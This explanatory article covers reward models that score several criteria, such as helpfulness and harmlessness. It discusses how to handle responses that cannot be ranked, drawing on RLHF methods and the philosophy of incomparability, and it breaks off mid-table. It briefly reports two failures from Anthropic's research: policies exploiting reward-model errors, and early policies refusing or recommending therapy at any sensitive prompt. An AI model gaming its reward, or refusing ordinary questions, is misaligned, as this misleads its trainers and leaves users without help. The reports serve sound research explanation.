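# Reward models with several criteria, and what to do when responses are incomparable

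## What is a reward model, and why give it more than one score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, or to select the best of several candidate responses. Most reward models return one number, but people judge responses on several criteria, such as whether an answer helps the person who asked and whether it could lead to harm. Because an answer can do well on one criterion and badly on another, some developers build reward models that return a separate score for each. Separate scores carry more information, but they don't always determine a ranking, so someone has to decide what to do when one response is more helpful and the other is safer.

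### From human choices to a score

Reward models became widespread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) describes the basic method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect human judgements of responses, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then train the language model to earn high scores. OpenAI set this pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Laboratories now combine RLHF with other methods, such as training on mathematics and other problems whose answers a program can check. They still rely on RLHF for qualities such as tone or clarity, where there is no correct answer to check against.

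A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for which is better. Developers ask for comparisons because judging is far easier than writing, as Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. Most people can recognise the better of two explanations even if they couldn't have written it.

To make a reward model, engineers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a number. They then adjust the whole model until its scores reproduce the labels as well as possible. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ +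 p₂). If each strength is written as exp(r), where the score r can be any number, positive or negative, the formula becomes

P(response 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own.

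Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model's probabilities fit the labels badly. For one preference pair it is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

and the reward model's parameters are those that make the average loss over all pairs smallest. Suppose the model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a judge will choose the higher-scoring response 69 times in 100. If the label agrees, the loss is 0.37. If the judge chose the other response, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. Two equal scores give a probability of one half. That is the nearest the formula comes to expressing doubt, and it cannot separate a judge who finds two responses equally good from one who finds them incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal either.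 As Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, observe, the Bradley-Terry model allows only clear preferences.

With a reward model in hand, developers turn to the language model itself, which in this role has the name policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the complete response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

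average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even when moving further would raise the score.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy optimised hard against it will learn to exploit its mistakes. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their preference pairs in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and checked the results with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores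 than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting its errors. The penalty did little to prevent this because they had set β to 0.001. The divergence was typically under 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected that they could have dropped it.

### What one score hides

A reward model has to compress many things into a single number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste and the habits of whoever did the labelling. The usual justification is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences satisfy certain conditions. One condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Lambert thinks that essentially none of the conditions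 hold for the preferences that RLHF collects.

Some of the compression happens before any model is trained on the data. Anthropic's early labelling interface offered an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every worker had to prefer one response. Bai and colleagues then discarded the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as either-or choices of equal weight, so the remaining data didn't show how strong each preference was.

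The standard early example of two criteria in conflict is the work of Bai and colleagues, who wanted an assistant that was both helpful and harmless. They largely let their crowdworkers decide what those words meant. They collected the two kinds of judgement separately, and did not ask the workers how much extra risk a given amount of extra help would justify. In one task, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In the other, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response.

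Bai and colleagues then fitted single-score reward models to different mixtures of the data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of ten per cent, always with 42,000 pairs in total. A model trained on only one kind of pair did significantly worse than chance on the other kind. Models trained only on helpfulness tended to rank the harmlessness pairs backwards, because in red-teaming conversations the more obliging response is often the harmful one. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would have ranked about half of those pairs correctly.

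Training on mixed data largely fixed this, especially in larger models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness pairs tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5 per cent in their largest (52 billion). They suggest that a mixed model may in effect classify the conversation and apply the matching standard. If so, a single score should work well when the prompt determines which criterion matters, as with a request for help robbing a bank, and less well when both criteria apply to the same prompt.

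At an earlier stage of the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues found the cause by plotting the policy's scores separately for red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. The scores on red-teaming prompts had risen to the extreme upper end of the range in the training data, while those on helpfulness prompts were still ordinary. Refusing is easy to learn, and a flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score. An average over both kinds of prompt would have shown only that the reward was rising.

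The single score was only part of the problem. The red-teaming workers had picked the worse response each time, so the data held few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and a second score would not have supplied them. Bai and colleagues partly remedied the problem by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The balance between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore depended on the mix of prompts, which is an odd way to set it. The training still mostly worked. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, reports that the policy trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone.

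More recent work on the same data suggests that the conflict persists inside the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 single-score models, some on helpfulness pairs, some on harmlessness pairs and some on both. In one example, a user asks for an email address. The harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, apparently treating the request as a breach of privacy. The helpfulness model scored the response with the information higher, and so did the model trained on both, but by a smaller margin.

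Tanwar and Atanasova then took the test items that at least one of the two specialist models had judged correctly and counted how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 57 per cent on helpfulness tasks and 62 per cent on harmlessness tasks, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The mixed models did well on plain instruction-following and some tests of simple refusal, and worst on items where the wrong answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. All the models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Given what Bai and colleagues found about size, the loss is likely to be smaller in a large reward model.

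An obvious alternative is to score each criterion separately. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) compares several methods that do this. One of them, Safe-RLHF, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a second model, which it calls a cost model, for harmfulness. Human annotators label the training data on both criteria. Each response then has a score vector, which is a list with one score per criterion. Developers can use the separate scores to see which criterion a policy does poorly on, and can change the balance between criteria later without collecting the judgements again. However, they can no longer assume that any two responses can be ranked.

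### Four answers about a painkiller

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is safe to take, and the system has four candidate answers. The two scores for each answer below are invented and run from 0 to 1. A higher harmlessness score means a safer answer.

| Answer | Content | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full dosing details, including the amounts at which the drug becomes dangerous | 0.90 | 0.30 |
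| B | The limit printed on the packet, with a warning about other medicines that contain the same drug | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | No figures, only advice to ask a pharmacist | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| D | A rough figure with no warnings | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Answer A works well for a careful parent, but it would also help someone planning an overdose. Answer C is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but it tells the user almost nothing.

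A and B are both more helpful and safer than D. One response Pareto-dominates another (named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto) if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A and B therefore each dominate D, but C does not, because D is more helpful than C. Drago and colleagues at one point use a stricter definition, better on all criteria, but both definitions give the same result here.

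None of A, B and C dominates another. Moving from A to B gains 0.30 in harmlessness and loses 0.35 in helpfulness. Moving from B to C gains 0.35 in harmlessness and loses 0.35 in helpfulness. Subtracting the losses from the gains doesn't show which option is better, because a tenth of a point of helpfulness may not be worth a tenth of a point of harmlessness, and the table doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The options that no available option dominates make up the Pareto front, which here consists of A, B and C.

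Dominance is a modest standard, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the criteria cover everything that matters. If D were the only answer in a language the user could read, it might be the best one despite its low scores. The second is that the scores are accurate. A scores only 0.05 higher than D on harmlessness, and an error in the reward model could easily account for that difference.

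A system can handle the answers left on the front in three ways. The first is to pick one. It might send B because it has to send something, but this choice doesn't imply that B is better than A or C. In training, picking would mean labelling one answer in each pair as preferred, perhaps by a coin toss, and the Bradley-Terry loss would treat that label the same as a considered judgement.

It can use a rule to combine each score vector into a single number. A plain average gives A 0.60 and both B and C 0.575, so A ranks first. If harmlessness counts for 60 per cent of the total instead of half, C ranks first with 0.65 and A drops to 0.54. Combining the scores always produces a ranking, and whoever sets the weights is responsible for it.

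Or the system can abstain, which means declining to rank or choose. During training, the pair A and B would push the reward model toward neither answer. In a live conversation, the chatbot would hold back all the candidates and perhaps ask who the medicine is for, or pass the question to a person. Answer C withholds the figures, but it is still a response with its own scores, so a system that sends it has chosen it over A and B rather than abstained.

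## When are two responses incomparable, and not merely equal or hard to judge?

If a judge declines to say whether answer A or answer C about the painkiller is better, what the developer should do next depends on the reason. More information would help a judge who is unsure, but not one who already knows everything relevant and still finds neither answer better.

Preference, ties, ignorance and incomparability are easy to confuse. B is clearly preferable to D because it dominates D. If someone reordered the sentences in B, the two versions would presumably be equally good, which is a tie. In a case of ignorance, one response may well be better, but the judge can't tell which. For example, a judge torn between A and C might choose easily after learning that the user is a nurse checking a patient's chart. Two responses are incomparable if no such information is missing, neither is better, and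 they still aren't equally good.

| Situation | What a fully informed judge would find | Effect of slightly improving one response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | One is better | Usually none |
| Tie | They are equally good | The improved one becomes better |
| Ignorance | One is better, or they are equal | The judge may still be unable to tell |
| Incomparability | Neither is better and they are not equal | Possibly none |

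Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests asking whether a choice would still be hard for someone with perfect knowledge of the facts and of what matters. If not, it is hard only because of ignorance. Nobody has such knowledge, so the question is hard to put to a real annotator, and ignorance is harder to detect than a tie.

### The small improvement test

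Philosophers distinguish ties from incomparability by improving one option slightly and comparing again. In *Hard Choices*, Ruth Chang (2017) traces the argument to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. For example, response A might score 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.30 for harmlessness, while response C scores 0.20 and 0.95. A+ is A with a clearer layout and a line about the symptoms of an overdose, which raise its scores to 0.92 and 0.32.

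1. A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C. A+ would then be better than C, which contradicts step 3. So A and C are not equally good.
5. A is therefore not better than C, not worse than C and not equal to it.

A single score cannot reproduce this pattern. If a reward model gave equal scores whenever neither response was better, A would score the same as C, and C the same as A+. A and A+ would then have the same score, although A+ is better. For the same reason, recording incomparable pairs as ties puts contradictions into the training data.

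The test needs an improvement that the judge can clearly notice but that still leaves the comparison with C unsettled. If the improvement might fall within the judge's margin of error, Chang recommends making it bigger. In her example of comparing apple pie with lemon sorbet, she adds a dollop of whipped cream to the pie, and if necessary a second dollop and some cinnamon. A gain of 0.02 in a reward model's scores could easily be noise, so a person would have to confirm that A+ is better than A. But a large enough improvement settles almost any comparison. For example, an answer as helpful as A and as safe as C would plainly beat C.

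Most of the philosophical dispute is about step 3. "I can't tell whether A+ is better than C" is a weaker statement than "A+ is not better than C", and only the stronger one supports the conclusion. Chang cites 2016 experimental work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make the judgements the test requires, but those judgements could still be mistaken.

### Values without a common unit

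*Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* (Chang) distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable options. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two options are incomparable if no positive relation holds between them, where a positive relation describes how the options do compare ("better than") and not how they fail to ("not better than"). If helpfulness and harmlessness are too different to measure on one scale, they are incommensurable, but that alone does not make A and C incomparable.

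Her example concerns justice and mercy, which plausibly share no unit. A state policy of proportional punishment is an instance of justice, and a parking warden who lets a driver off a ticket shows mercy. The policy is still better than the warden's act at making the state politically legitimate, so the options can be ranked even though the values behind them share no unit. Options that do share a unit can always be compared, so incomparable options never share one.

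The example also shows that things can be compared only in some respect, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Mercy might be more godly than justice, for instance. Similarly, A might be better than C for the person who asked, but the two might be incomparable when the judge considers everyone who might read the answer. An annotator told only to "choose the better response" has to guess which comparison the developer wants.

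Writers disagree on what "incommensurable" and "incomparable" mean. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, uses them as synonyms. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options "incommensurable" when neither is preferred and they are not equal, which is what "incomparable" means here. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" only for the lack of a numerical scale.

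The distinction suggests an argument against having reward models score each criterion separately. A helpfulness score of 3 and a harmfulness score of 2 don't show how good a response is overall, because the two scores share no unit. Yet two responses scored this way may be easy to rank. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a refusal is better for humanity than instructions. So perhaps developers should ask annotators directly which response is better for humanity, and train one reward model on their answers. The annotators would weigh help against harm case by case, so engineers wouldn't have to choose fixed weights that might fail on new kinds of prompt.

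This works best for prompts like the one about the bomb, where nearly everyone agrees. On harder prompts, the reward model would still put every response on one scale even with the direct question, and the labels would hide how annotators traded one criterion against another. An annotator who found A and C incomparable would still have to choose one. The argument does show that a missing unit is not enough reason to stop ranking.

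### Five explanations of a failed comparison

Suppose careful judges accept that neither A nor C is better than the other, and that replacing A with A+, a slightly improved version, doesn't change this. Philosophers disagree about how to explain this.

Raz holds that such options are incomparable. If two options can compare only as better, worse or equally good, and the test has excluded all three, then they can't be compared. Raz must then explain how anyone could choose between them rationally. His answer, as Chang reports it in *Hard Choices*, uses a pear and a banana that are incomparable as desserts. Wanting the pear is not a reason that counts in comparing them, but since the comparison doesn't settle the choice, wanting the pear can make it rational to take it.

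Chang replies that if the want mattered from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, bringing it in changes the question. This dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because under some rules a consideration counts only when other reasons leave the matter open, as when a school draws lots among equally qualified applicants. Chang herself notes that Raz may be assuming that a choice needs only some reason in its favour and no overall reason against it.

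Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". She imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse". Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person would call them incomparable because neither tastes better, overlooking that they are equally good. Chang thinks that people who recognise only three relations overlook parity in the same way.

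Chang holds that options on a par are comparable because there is a difference in value between them, and that difference has a size. When one option is better, the size is above zero and the difference favours that option. When they are equal, the size is zero. When they are on a par, the size is above zero but the difference favours neither option. Lemon sorbet and apple pie, for example, differ in tastiness, though neither tastes better. If they were incomparable, there would be no such difference at all. They do seem comparable, because a thimbleful of sorbet is clearly worse than a generous slice of pie. Chang goes further in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), arguing that bearers of value are never incomparable.

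A sceptic can accept what Chang reports about the desserts and still deny that the difference has a size. Elsewhere she gives a more direct argument, which can be applied to the painkiller answers. A version of A could have so little useful content that C is clearly better. Adding helpfulness in tiny steps would eventually turn that version into A. Chang argues that one tiny step on a single criterion cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so A and C must be comparable too. This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, so people who distrust that reasoning have reason to distrust Chang's argument as well.

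Another explanation is that one of the answers is better, or they are equal, and the judges can't tell which. Philosophers call this view epistemicism, and Wang describes it as a minority position. The argument for it is that options with several criteria are complicated and human judgement has a margin of error. A judge who can't tell whether A is better than C often won't be able to tell whether A+ is either, so ignorance would explain why a small improvement doesn't settle the comparison.

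Chang argues against ignorance as the explanation by using cases in which the judge is the authority. Someone who has tasted both desserts is the authority on which tastes better to them now, so ignorance is unlikely to be the problem. Wang uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard even with exact forecasts of both outcomes. These cases show that ignorance is probably not the full explanation, but they don't rule it out for any given pair of responses. Annotators rarely have the dessert taster's authority. They may have it over which tone they prefer, but not over which dosing advice is safer. Chang argues that people can be sure enough for practical purposes even without such authority, though they need more confidence when the stakes are higher. For reward models, ignorance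 is therefore the first explanation to rule out, by giving annotators more context or asking better-informed ones.

John Broome proposes vagueness instead. For a man with thinning hair, "he is bald" may be neither true nor false. Broome thinks "A is better than C" may also be neither true nor false, whereas it would be false if A and C were incomparable. His argument can be applied to a series of answers that improve gradually, from one plainly worse than C to one plainly better, with a middle stretch where they are supposedly incomparable with C. Nobody can say exactly where the stretch ends, so its upper edge should be vague. At that edge there would be an answer X for which "C is better than X" is false and "X is better than C" is neither true nor false. Broome holds that X then has an advantage over C, and that even the slightest advantage makes a thing better, which he calls the collapsing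 principle. "X is better than C" would then be true after all, so the edge cannot be vague. Either the stretch has a sharp boundary, which is hard to believe, or it is vague all the way through and contains no incomparability.

Chang objects that the collapsing principle is plausible only for things measurable in units. Broome supports the principle with the example of weight, where the scales tip toward the heavier object however small the difference. But if goodness has no unit, an asymmetry in favour of X need not make X better. This is a good objection because the values in dispute seem to have no unit. Chang also objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy, since a person could settle them any way they liked. This objection is weaker, because people do agonise over choices that turn out to matter little.

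Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz start from the preferences a reasonable person is permitted to have. One option is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. If some permissible orderings put A first and others put C first, neither is better. We can apply this to the painkiller answers in a simple way by supposing that a reasonable person could give harmlessness anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the total weight.

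| Answer | Total with 40% on harmlessness | Total with 60% on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| A+ | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.65 |

A+ beats A at both ends of the range, but whether either of them beats C depends on the weight. This is the pattern from the small improvement test, and it arises here without any new relation between responses. Hájek and Rabinowicz also treat comparability as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the permissible orderings agree. If every weight in the range counts equally, A beats C in about 59 per cent of the orderings and A+ beats C in about 67 per cent, so the small improvement raises the share without settling the comparison.

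This explanation is the easiest to build into a reward model, but someone has to decide which orderings are permissible. They would have to justify a limit of 40 per cent, just as they would a single weight. Chang is sympathetic to Rabinowicz's approach but notes that it depends on the theory that a thing is good if it is fitting to favour it.

### Preferences without completeness

Decision theorists describe the same possibilities with one relation, x ≿ y, which means "x is at least as good as y". x is better than y if x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not. They are tied if both hold, and incomparable if neither does. Completeness, the condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, requires at least one of the two to hold for every x and y, so it rules out incomparability. Parity also counts as a violation, because the notation cannot distinguish it from Raz's incomparability. Ignorance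 does not violate completeness, because a ranking can be complete even if the judge doesn't know it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that a person can always decide between two alternatives, and they adopted this assumption, known as completeness, only provisionally. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann developed a parallel theory that omits it. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the utility axioms, inaccurate as a description of people and hard to accept even as a standard for them. Drago and colleagues report that he thought forcing a choice on someone who can't decide violates their rationality. The usual defence of completeness is that a person with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades that ends in a loss.

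Aumann kept a single utility function but weakened what it means. If one option is better than another, its utility is higher, but a higher utility does not imply that the option is better. A reward model's single score could be read the same way. The model might score A above C even though the two are incomparable, and the scores alone would not reveal this. In a correction, Aumann (1964) reported that one theorem was false as stated, though it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference. A ranking that requires agreement among a fixed list of expected scores meets that condition.

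Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok recovered the lost information in 2004 by using several utility functions at once. Their theorem concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy that answers a prompt with A half the time and C the other half is a lottery over responses. In the simplest case, with finitely many outcomes, the theorem makes three assumptions about ≿:

- It is a preorder. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
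- It satisfies independence. Mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how they compare.
- It is continuous. If p₁ ≿ q₁, p₂ ≿ q₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach p and q, then p ≿ q.

A preference satisfies all three if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

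where E_p[u] is the average of u under p. One lottery is at least as good as another only if every utility in the set agrees. It is better if, in addition, at least one utility ranks it strictly higher. If some utilities favour p and others favour q, the two are incomparable. When U contains a single function, the preference is complete and the result reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, strengthened the theorem by showing that the set can always consist of utilities that each rank the better lottery strictly higher.

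For the painkiller answers, U could contain the totals for every harmlessness weight from 40 to 60 per cent. Only the two ends of the range need checking, because if both favour the same answer, so does every weight between them. The mathematics is compatible with each of the philosophical accounts. Hájek and Rabinowicz could read the members of U as permissible orderings, and Broome could read them as different ways to make a vague word precise. An epistemicist could read them as guesses about the one correct ranking, but would then have reason to give each guess a probability and average them, which produces a complete ranking again.

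Each member of U is a complete way of weighing the criteria against one another, not a single criterion. A preference over many criteria can therefore be complete if U has only one member. In Wang's example, a shopper may be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, so the bundles are tied. Another shopper may find the same bundles incomparable. The difference comes from the shoppers' preferences, since apples and oranges are equally unlike in both cases.

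For the same reason, a pair of responses can conflict on two criteria and still have a clear winner. Suppose adding a link to the manufacturer's leaflet raises answer C's helpfulness from 0.20 to 0.30 and lowers its harmlessness from 0.95 to 0.94. Neither version Pareto-dominates the other, but the new one is better unless a point of harmlessness is worth at least ten points of helpfulness, which means a weight of about 91 per cent on harmlessness. The new version therefore scores higher at every harmlessness weight between 40 and 60 per cent. A system that treated every pair without a Pareto-dominant response as incomparable would in effect allow all weights from 0 to 100 per cent, and would leave these two unranked.

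## How is a reward model with several scores trained?

The scores for the four painkiller answers were invented, but in practice a model produces the score vector. Developers can train a separate reward model for each criterion, train one model that returns all the scores, or have a language model grade each response against written criteria.

| Design | What people provide | What training minimises | Main cost |
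|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | Pairs of responses, with a winner on one criterion | Bradley-Terry loss, once for each criterion | A complete model to train and run for each criterion |
| One model with several outputs | Single responses, with a rating on each criterion | Squared error between predicted and actual ratings | Careful ratings, ideally from several people per response |
| Rubric grader | A written description of each criterion | Nothing, if an existing model does the grading | Repeated language model calls for every new response |

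### A separate model for each criterion

This design trains each reward model on ordinary preference pairs that annotators labelled for its criterion, minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. The helpfulness and harmlessness pairs can come from different prompts, so annotators don't have to judge the same response on both criteria. The data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic already has this form. Developers still use it widely, and Tanwar and Atanasova report more than 28,000 downloads a month as of October 2026.

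Training separate reward models requires a complete language model for each criterion, and the gain in accuracy seems to depend on model size. In the SmolLM2 family, Tanwar and Atanasova's two specialist models averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs at 135 million parameters, compared with 64.4 per cent for a single model trained on both kinds of pair. At 1.7 billion parameters, the specialists averaged 74.1 per cent and the single model 73.2 per cent. The advantage of separate models shrank from six points to one, which fits what Bai and colleagues found about size, but the GPT-2 models show no such trend.

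Scores from separate models are also awkward to add up. A gap of 2 between two responses means the model predicts that 88 per cent of judges will prefer the higher-scoring one, since σ(2) is about 0.88. The gap measures how predictable the judges are on that criterion, not how much the criterion matters. If annotators agree about tone more often than about safety, the tone scores will spread further apart, and a plain sum will give tone more influence than intended.

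### One model with several outputs

A design that needs less compute uses one language model with several output layers, called heads. Each head converts the same internal state into a score for one criterion, so one pass through the model produces the whole score vector.

The best-known dataset for this design is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which contains about 37,000 samples rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA built it to keep reward models from learning accidental patterns, such as a preference for long but unhelpful responses. When a model predicts verbosity separately, its scores for quality are less likely to depend on length.

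Annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on every criterion, and the model minimises the squared error, summed over the criteria k:

loss = Σ_k (predicted_k − rating_k)²

Suppose an annotator rates a response 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, and the model predicts 3.2 and 3.4. The squared-error loss from these two heads is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and training moves both predictions toward the ratings.

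Ratings contain information that preference pairs leave out. Two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same pairwise label as two rated 2 and 3. Annotators can also rate responses that may be incomparable, such as painkiller answers A and C, without saying which is better.

A further advantage is that scores are comparable across prompts. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out that a response with a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a score of 2 on another, because only differences between scores on the same prompt affect the loss. This matters when a developer applies a fixed threshold, such as rejecting every response below a certain harmlessness score, but not when they use a weighted sum to compare two answers to the same prompt.

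But good ratings are expensive. The first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's contractor engaged about 1,000 people, and at least three of them rated each response. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators, then to 0.79 after more filtering. For coherence and complexity, it ended at only 0.43, so the heads for those criteria learn from much noisier labels.

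The filtering removed about half of all annotations, as well as about a tenth of the samples because annotators' helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such differences can reflect personal preference as well as misunderstanding. The cleaned data therefore probably has too few of the responses that people value differently, which are the hardest to compare.

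When trained on the first HelpSteer dataset, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 66.1 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. When trained on HelpSteer2, which has fewer rated responses, it scored 88.8 per cent. Better annotation may explain the improvement, but so may the stronger language models that generated the responses in HelpSteer2.

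### Grading against written criteria

A developer can also write a rubric, which defines each criterion, and ask a language model to assign the scores. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a version tested on HelpSteer2's five criteria. Each request contains the definition of one criterion and all the candidate responses, so the model scores them side by side. The system repeats the request several times to make the scores less erratic.

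Adding a criterion then takes a paragraph of text instead of thousands of new ratings. A rubric can also be specific to one prompt. For the painkiller question, its points might be that the answer states the limit on the packet and warns about other medicines that contain the same drug. A grader can check those points more reliably than it can judge "harmlessness" in general. However, someone has to write the points for each prompt, and a response can satisfy all of them and still be bad in a way the writer did not foresee.

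An existing model can do the grading without further training, but this takes more computation. Grading on two criteria with five repetitions takes ten requests for each set of answers, whereas a model with several heads needs one pass per answer. The grader also has its own biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. Developers can also train a grader on human preferences, and Wang and colleagues report that reward models that write out an assessment outperformed their ordinary scoring models.

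Many developers use a rubric grader only once, to produce training data for a cheaper model. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, contains about 240,000 responses that GPT-4 rated on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, along with an overall score. A model with several heads can be trained to predict those ratings with the same squared-error loss. Its scores then estimate the ratings GPT-4 would give, which may differ from a person's.

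### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, developed the multi-head design further than HelpSteer had. Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it on eight public datasets with about 585,000 rated examples (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). Newer models perform better, but ArmoRM still shows clearly how the parts of such a model fit together.

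Its 19 criteria include the five from HelpSteer and the five from UltraFeedback. Another five concern code, such as its style and readability, and three are general quality ratings. Only one directly concerns safety, a safe-or-unsafe label on 30,000 examples. The selection seems to reflect which datasets were available more than any view about what makes a response good.

Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness as separate criteria because human annotators rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, under different instructions. No example had ratings on all 19 criteria, so they computed the loss only on the ratings each example had.

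For the regression stage, they took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on preference pairs, froze its parameters, and fitted 19 linear heads on top. This is ordinary linear regression, which takes almost no compute, and they ran it on a CPU without a graphics card. But each head can only reweight features that the pairwise model had already learned.

The 19 scores then have to become one number. Wang and colleagues considered fixed weights too rigid, because safety matters a great deal for a prompt that invites a dangerous answer and very little for a mathematics problem. They added a gating network, a small network that reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and returns 19 weights. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The final score is

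R = Σ_k g_k(prompt) × r′_k(prompt, response)

where g_k is the weight on criterion k and r′_k is the corrected score for that criterion. To train the gating network, they froze everything else and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss on ten collections of preference pairs.

The correction deals with length. Most of the 19 scores tended to rise with verbosity, and weights that cannot be negative cannot cancel this out. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a share of the verbosity score from every other score:

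r′_k = r_k − λ_k × r_verbosity

Each λ_k was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback responses. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. The helpfulness score of a wordy response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.53, while that of a short response with 0.7 and 0.2 drops to 0.64, so the short one now ranks higher. The same λ_k applies to every response, so the correction also penalises a long answer to a question that needs one.

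The gating network's weights rank any two responses unless their totals are equal. The network takes only the prompt as input, so it returns one set of weights for all four painkiller answers. A scores higher than C if harmlessness gets 40 per cent of the weight, but lower if it gets 60 per cent. The network learns this weight from preference pairs, each labelled with a winner, rather than having an engineer set it. Annotators who rate responses separately don't have to choose between A and C, but the second stage of training reintroduces those forced choices.

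On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored much higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model of the same size, and nearly as high as NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model.

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry, 8 billion | ArmoRM, 8 billion | HelpSteer2, 340 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
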